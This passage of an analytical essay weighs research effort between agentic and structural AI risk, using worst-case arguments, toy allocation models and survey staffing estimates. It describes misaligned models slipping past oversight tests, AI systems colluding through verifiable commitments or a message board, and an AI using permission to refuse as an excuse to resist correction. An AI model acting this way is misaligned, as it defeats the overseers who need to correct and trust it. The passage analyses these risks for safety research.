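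A critic of that essay replied that problems with expected-utility theory may be clues to a much better theory, as unexplained results in physics were before Einstein. That may be true, but physicists who found results that Newton's laws couldn't explain kept using the laws until they had something better, and engineers still use those laws to design bridges. If alignment researchers stopped describing systems in terms of goals and beliefs now, they would lose predictions about deception and shutdown that nothing else yet provides, so the objection succeeds against anyone who proposes that they stop.

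The objection does not rule out adding a post-agent frame. A researcher who uses Flint's definition to study a predictor, its users and the programs around it can still ask what any agent in that system believes and wants. The objection also doesn't require researchers to keep assuming a fixed policy where that assumption misleads them, as it may with systems that keep learning or merge with others. A post-agent frame that also replaced descriptions in terms of goals would have to predict, without mentioning beliefs, that a robot will start guarding its off switch when it learns that the switch works.

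## How to divide research effort

Even if researchers need the language of goals and beliefs to predict deception or resistance to shutdown, they still have to decide how many people should work on those problems. The objectors answer with premise 4, that the worst case should get research effort first. Taken literally, this means that work on competition, institutions and groups of AI systems has to wait until the agent problem has all the people and money it can use.

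People don't usually plan only for the worst case. A coastal city may fear a tsunami most, but it still pays for firefighters, and nobody thinks this means it is neglecting the tsunami risk. Objectors who argue from the worst case need to explain why AI is different.

### When to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that researchers have several separate reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. Mary Phuong, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to concentrate on the cases where they do, even if those cases are unlikely. Premise 4 is about which cases to concentrate on, but the most familiar argument for it is about whether things will go badly.

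That argument assumes something may be working against you. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people who check everything an unaligned AI proposes to do. The AI will probably find something harmful that they miss, so it hardly matters that few of the available actions are harmful. The argument fits a coherent agent with the wrong goal very well. A structural failure has no such adversary, but many people may try to get around its remedies. If a law that requires human managers exempts companies with fewer than five employees, large firms will split into thousands of tiny ones. Legislators then have to look for loopholes much as engineers look for gaps in a test environment. The argument doesn't apply to something like a flash crash, where nothing is trying to get past a safeguard.

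The argument is also conditional. Engineers who have built an AI that works against them should be extremely careful, but this is no evidence that they will build one. Shlegeris had confused these points until shortly before he wrote the essay. A misaligned AI may try to defeat its overseers, but the algorithm that trains it isn't trying to produce a misaligned AI, so what matters during training is how often it would produce a dangerous model. If 20 of every 100 training runs would do so, a method that cuts this to 2 removes nine tenths of the risk. But a test that catches nine of the ten tricks a dangerous model could use to pass achieves almost nothing, because the model will use the tenth.

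How often training produces dangerous models is a question about probability, and so is how often an automated economy would leave people without influence. Anyone who answers either question by assuming the worst will get it wrong.

Researchers also assume the worst because they want solutions that work in general. Cryptographers who design a way to communicate privately assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a method that works against the eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. Similarly, a method that gets safe work out of a scheming AI should get safe work out of a harmless one. But the method may not help with structural failure, which is a different problem and doesn't require any scheming.

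This way of working also depends on other people making different assumptions. Shlegeris mentions researchers who expect tools for looking inside a model to exist, but assume they won't have them so that they develop a training method that doesn't need them. Likewise, people who look for alignment methods that a company could adopt without losing to its rivals often assume no help from international coordination. Both assumptions are sensible for one team, but if the whole field made them, nobody would build the tools or work on the coordination.

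Another of Shlegeris's reasons is directly about allocation. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on the gap between progress in alignment and the difficulty of the problem:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − progress))

A small amount of extra progress then raises the chance of success, P, in proportion to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when P is 50%, and 0.0099 when P is 1% or 99%. The same project therefore does about 25 times as much good when the odds are even as when success or failure is almost certain.

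People who think catastrophe is unlikely should therefore work on worlds that are somewhat worse than they expect, while people who think it is likely should work on better ones. Both groups can accept that the scenario they work on is improbable. But this reasoning doesn't favour the worst case as such, since the most hopeless worlds are among those where extra work achieves least. It also applies to structural failure. Someone who thinks that a superintelligent agent would almost certainly win, but that a slow loss of influence might or might not be prevented, may have more reason to work on the slow loss.

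Shlegeris adds that a good outcome may depend on avoiding many unlikely failures. For example, a terrorist could join the team that labels training data and poison the data. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he thinks there are probably a hundred equally plausible scenarios. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is a reason for some people to work through a long list of dangers, so it supports breadth more than concentration. It applies particularly well to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks. Ryan Greenblatt also pointed out to Shlegeris that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, which is a reason to worry more about every danger but doesn't help anyone choose which to prioritize.

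### The worst outcome and the expected loss

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. One would lower the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 9%, and the other would lower the chance of a structural catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The funder counts the takeover as a loss of 100 and the structural catastrophe, which some people would survive, as a loss of 80. The takeover project reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the structural project reduces it by 0.05 × 80 = 4, so a funder who wants to minimize expected loss chooses the structural project.

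A funder who only wants to make the worst possible outcome less bad has no reason to prefer either project, because a takeover remains possible with both. To choose between them, the funder needs a rule that puts reducing the probability of the worst outcome before everything else. That rule favors the takeover project even if it lowers the chance of a takeover only from 10% to 9.99%. It also requires the funder to abandon that project as soon as someone describes a worse possibility, however unlikely, such as a permanent dictatorship that tortures its citizens. Few people would accept such a rule for their own savings or health.

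The rule doesn't favour research on agents if structural failure can also end in extinction. Uncertainty about the probabilities is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't favour that research either, because people know just as little about the probability of structural failure.

The objectors' argument from timing is stronger. A takeover leaves no second chance, so people have to finish the relevant research before anyone builds a system that could attempt one. This is a good reason to do some agent research early, but it doesn't settle how much to do in total. Institutions can also take decades to build, so some structural work has to start early too, which weakens the timing argument.

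### A toy model of the split

The disagreement becomes clearer in a toy model, whose numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. Let x be the share of research effort that goes to agentic risk, meaning catastrophe caused by coherent agents with the wrong goals. The rest, 1 − x, goes to structural risk. Let the total benefit be

B(x) = a√x + b√(1 − x)

Here a is the probability of an agentic catastrophe times its severity times its tractability (how much a given amount of work can do about it), and b is the same product for structural risk. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since people tend to do the most promising work first. Quadrupling the effort on a problem therefore only doubles the benefit.

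At the best split, moving a little effort from one side to the other makes no difference, so

a / (2√x) = b / (2√(1 − x))

and therefore

x / (1 − x) = (a/b)²

Suppose an agentic catastrophe is twice as likely as a structural one, and the two are equally severe and equally tractable. Then a is twice b, x/(1 − x) is 4, and x is 0.8, so a fifth of the effort should still go to structural risk. If structural work is instead twice as tractable as work on agents, a and b are equal and the best split is even.

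Tractability could favour either side. A company can install a new monitoring tool within weeks, while a proposal to tax automated companies has no effect until a government adopts it. But one good law can affect thousands of companies, and a tool that catches today's models may fail on the next ones.

The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, the benefit is a·ln(x) + b·ln(1 − x), and the best split satisfies x/(1 − x) = a/b. If a is twice b, x is 2/3 instead of 0.8. Without diminishing returns, the benefit is ax + b(1 − x), and all the effort should go to whichever risk has the larger coefficient. This is one case in which premise 4 would be literally true.

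Another case is a problem on which partial progress is worthless. Shlegeris's point about tricks suggests that agentic risk could be like this, since blocking nine tricks out of ten may be no better than blocking none. Suppose agentic work brings a benefit of a if it gets at least 70% of the effort, and otherwise nothing. If a is 2 and b is 1, giving it exactly 70% is best, because the total benefit is 2 + √0.3, or about 2.55, compared with 1 if all the effort goes to structural risk. But if a is 0.4, the same split brings a total of only about 0.95, so agentic work should get nothing. A threshold can be a reason to concentrate on agentic risk or to stop working on it. The objectors would have to argue that the threshold exists and that researchers can reach it.

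Even people who agree on the best split need to know the present split to decide where the next researcher should work. In the original model, the marginal value of agentic work is a/(2√x), which falls as x rises. Let a be 2 and b be 1. If 95% of the effort already went to agents, the marginal value would be about 1.03 for agentic work and 2.24 for structural work. An objector who thinks agents are twice as important should then recommend structural work, but should recommend agentic work if the present split were even.

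The objector's opponents may think that structural risk is twice as important, which puts their ideal x at 0.2. The two sides disagree about where the next researcher should work only if the current x is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, both should want to move effort in the same direction.

The exact split also matters less than one might expect. When a is twice b, an even split achieves about 95% as much as the best split, and adding one researcher for every nine already working would make up the difference.

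### What is known about the present split

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a survey of work published between the end of November 2024 and the end of November 2025. It sorts the field into research agendas, mostly by method, and estimates how many people work on many of them. These are some of the estimates, in full-time staff:

| Agenda | Aim | Staff |
|---|---|---|
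| Iterative alignment | Improve models by adjusting their outputs in training | More than 500 |
| Deception tests | Find out whether models deceive people | 30–80 |
| Scheming tests | Catch models that hide a long-term aim | 30–60 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Test and audit groups of AI systems | 10–15 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Predict how AI systems affect one another | 10 |
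| "Aligning what?" | Find alternatives to agent-level models of alignment | 5–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Prove what powerful agents will tend to do | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Preserve an agent's goals when it modifies itself | 1–10 |

Adding up these rows would not give x. Arb Research lists some people, including Andrew Critch and Jan Kulveit, under several agendas. The agendas also don't correspond to the two risks. Research on multiple AIs includes studies of how they might secretly work together, which is at least partly an agentic risk, and *Gradual Disempowerment* appears under an agenda about whose values AI should follow. Most importantly, the review deliberately excludes policy, strategy, resilience and indirect risk, which probably include much of the work on structural failure. A small number in the table could therefore mean either that few people work on a problem or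 that they work on it in areas the review excludes.

Arb also warns that its staff spent only about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the work. A reader from AE Studio, one of the organizations the review covers, found that it listed three of AE Studio's publications under titles that don't exist.

Counting publications gives a similar pattern and has similar problems. The compact edition of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 44 publications for sparse coding, a single method of looking inside models. It lists 22 for control, which tries to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it, 13 for "Aligning what?" and 10 for agent foundations. These figures are a poor guide to effort because some kinds of research produce many short papers and others produce a few long ones.

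The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts agendas by the problems they could help with if they succeeded, using a list of thirteen problems that the researcher davidad drew up in 2023. It counts 29 agendas for goals that go wrong in new situations, 26 for AI that fools its supervisors, and 8 for instrumental convergence. Only 3 address the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, and 4 address making the transition to advanced AI fair and avoiding undue concentration of power. One agenda can count towards several problems. The list contains far more problems with AI systems than with society, so agendas about institutions have fewer categories to be counted under.

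Arb's difficulty labels have a similar limitation: they measure how hard it is to align an AI, and don't cover structural failure. Arb classes control, deception tests and tiling agents as work on the "worst case", meaning a world where power-seeking is common and AI systems deceive people without having practised. It labels the search for alternatives to agent-level models "mixed".

None of these sources justifies a figure for x. By the staff estimates, five to ten people are looking for alternatives to agent-level models, and at least fifty times as many work on iterative alignment. Even if the search for alternatives is a waste of time, it diverts very few people from the worst case. According to Arb, people usually justify iterative alignment by arguing that language models don't seem very dangerous and that deception is hard for them to learn. An objector who wants more people to work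 on scheming agents has much more to gain by recruiting from iterative alignment.

The total amount of safety research isn't fixed. Arb estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it compares. If a company with 1,000 employees has 30 people working on safety, it could hire ten more without moving anyone from one risk to the other.

Funders provide limited information about how to divide research effort. In August 2026 EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and announced a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million in seed money. The new fund will mainly support technical AI safety and AI governance, along with supporting fields such as forecasting. Its scope explicitly includes "post-AGI governance", which concerns how to run a society after AI can do most human work. The fund could therefore support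 research on gradual disempowerment, but EA Funds didn't announce how it would divide the money between areas. It plans to publish quarterly totals by cause area, starting before the end of 2026.

EA Funds expects far more money to arrive, and cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropic spending. It thinks there will be a shortage of organizations that can use the money well, and especially of people to found them. If so, the split in a few years will depend heavily on which organizations exist by then. To keep the option of spending more on structural risk, a fund would have to start some of those organizations now.

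### What each side would fund

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a good example of an agent-centred programme. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model, using more robust training and AI assistance for its human overseers. The second is to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, by monitoring it and restricting its access to other systems. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would support both. Developers could eventually combine the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

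The paper's corresponding author is Rohin Shah, the critic of coherence arguments. He needn't have changed his mind about them, because monitoring a system is worthwhile if it might be misaligned for any reason. The programme doesn't require the strong form of premise 1, let alone the belief that all capable systems maximize expected utility.

Objectors who lean towards theory would put more effort into agent foundations. According to Arb Research, the plan is to understand agents and optimization well enough to prove what a safe system must be like, and then to design one. Elliott Thornley's work on agents that don't care when they are shut down is a smaller project of this kind, and it relies on the preferential gaps that he used against the coherence theorems. The obvious risk is that companies will build dangerous systems before the theorists finish their proofs. But theory needs few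 resources, and so few people work in the area that a handful more could make a noticeable difference.

People who worry about structural failure want researchers to study what happens between systems. Some want more realistic game theory for markets and societies full of AI agents. Others want to treat institutions, economies and cultures as things people can align or fail to align. "Aligning what?" aims to do this, and is the closest existing work to a post-agent frame. A third proposal is to train AI to follow civic principles that people with different values could agree on, instead of anyone's particular goals.

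These proposals are harder to test than a monitoring tool. Researchers can put a hundred AI systems in a simulated market, but the result may depend on how the simulation represents governments and voters. Without a connection to policy, the research could produce good models of a disaster that nobody is in a position to prevent. A reasonable structural programme would therefore also pay for lawyers, economists and people who know how governments work. A review of technical research would not count most of these people.

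### Projects that reduce both risks

At the best split in the toy model, a little more effort does the same amount of good on either risk. A project that helps with both risks is therefore a better use of that effort than a specialized project if it helps with each risk more than half as much as the specialized project helps with one. This holds for any values of a and b, so people who disagree about those values can still agree on the project.

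Interpretability passes this test less clearly than its supporters may hope. It could help a great deal against a deceptive agent, but it would reveal nothing wrong with the delivery and tax systems described earlier, which harmed the drivers without any hidden goals. Its main use against structural failure is indirect. If people can check that an AI adviser is honest, they have more reason to believe it when it warns them that the drivers are being harmed.

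Monitoring groups of agents is more promising. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board, and a tool that detected unexpected traffic between supposedly separate systems might have revealed the coordination early. The same tool could detect two pricing programs that keep raising prices in response to each other, even though no deception is involved. Arb's agenda on tools for multiple AIs includes such audits and has an estimated staff of only 10 to 15.

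Incident reporting helps for a similar reason. The UK's AI Security Institute counted all its test runs, which made its report a good guide to how often agents misbehave. Reports on lost jobs, failed appeals against automated decisions or markets that nobody understood could show how common structural harms are. They would have to include damage with no single culprit, which a company might not consider an incident.

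Limits on racing may help both sides the most. In the earlier example of two companies, each does better by handing important decisions to AI, whatever the other does. If a regulator fined each company 2 for handing over, each would do better by keeping people in charge, whatever the other did. A company that handed over alone would get 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get if both kept people in charge. If both handed over, each would get 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 it would get by keeping people in charge alone. The fine would also give engineers more time to test a system for hidden goals before their employer put it in charge. However, it only works if the regulator can detect violations and companies can't escape by moving abroad.

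### When reducing one risk increases the other

Some research that would help companies cooperate could also help AI systems conspire. Arb Research lists work on commitments that AI systems could make to one another and verify. Two companies' AI advisers could use these commitments to agree not to hand over decisions, without waiting for a regulator, but misaligned systems could also use them to promise each other a share of whatever they gained by deceiving their owners. Funders can reduce this danger by supporting agreements that people can read and cancel, though agreements that are easy to cancel are less binding.

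A reader of the review argued that control research makes catastrophe more likely by preventing small failures that would have warned people. People do miss those warnings if a company blocks every attempt at sabotage and tells nobody. But a blocked attempt can serve as a warning if the company reports it, so the problem is a reason to fund reporting alongside control rather than to stop funding control.

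Obedience is a harder case because an AI that always does what its owner says is much less likely to take over on its own initiative, but it also makes it easier for a ruler to ignore everyone else. In the toy model, the net benefit of obedience research is the amount it reduces agentic risk minus the harm it does by concentrating power. This could be negative even if the research succeeds perfectly.

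One proposed compromise, which Arb also lists, is to design AI agents that obey the law. A general's AI would then refuse to fire on a lawful protest. But a ruler who controls the legislature can outlaw the protest. An AI that decides for itself which orders are legal also has some freedom to disobey, which a misaligned AI could use as an excuse to resist correction.

Designers might avoid the worst of this by letting an AI refuse to act but never resist being switched off. The general could then turn off an AI that refused to fire, but couldn't make it fire. He could still replace it with an AI that wasn't trained to refuse, so the design would protect people only if someone else decided which systems the army could use.
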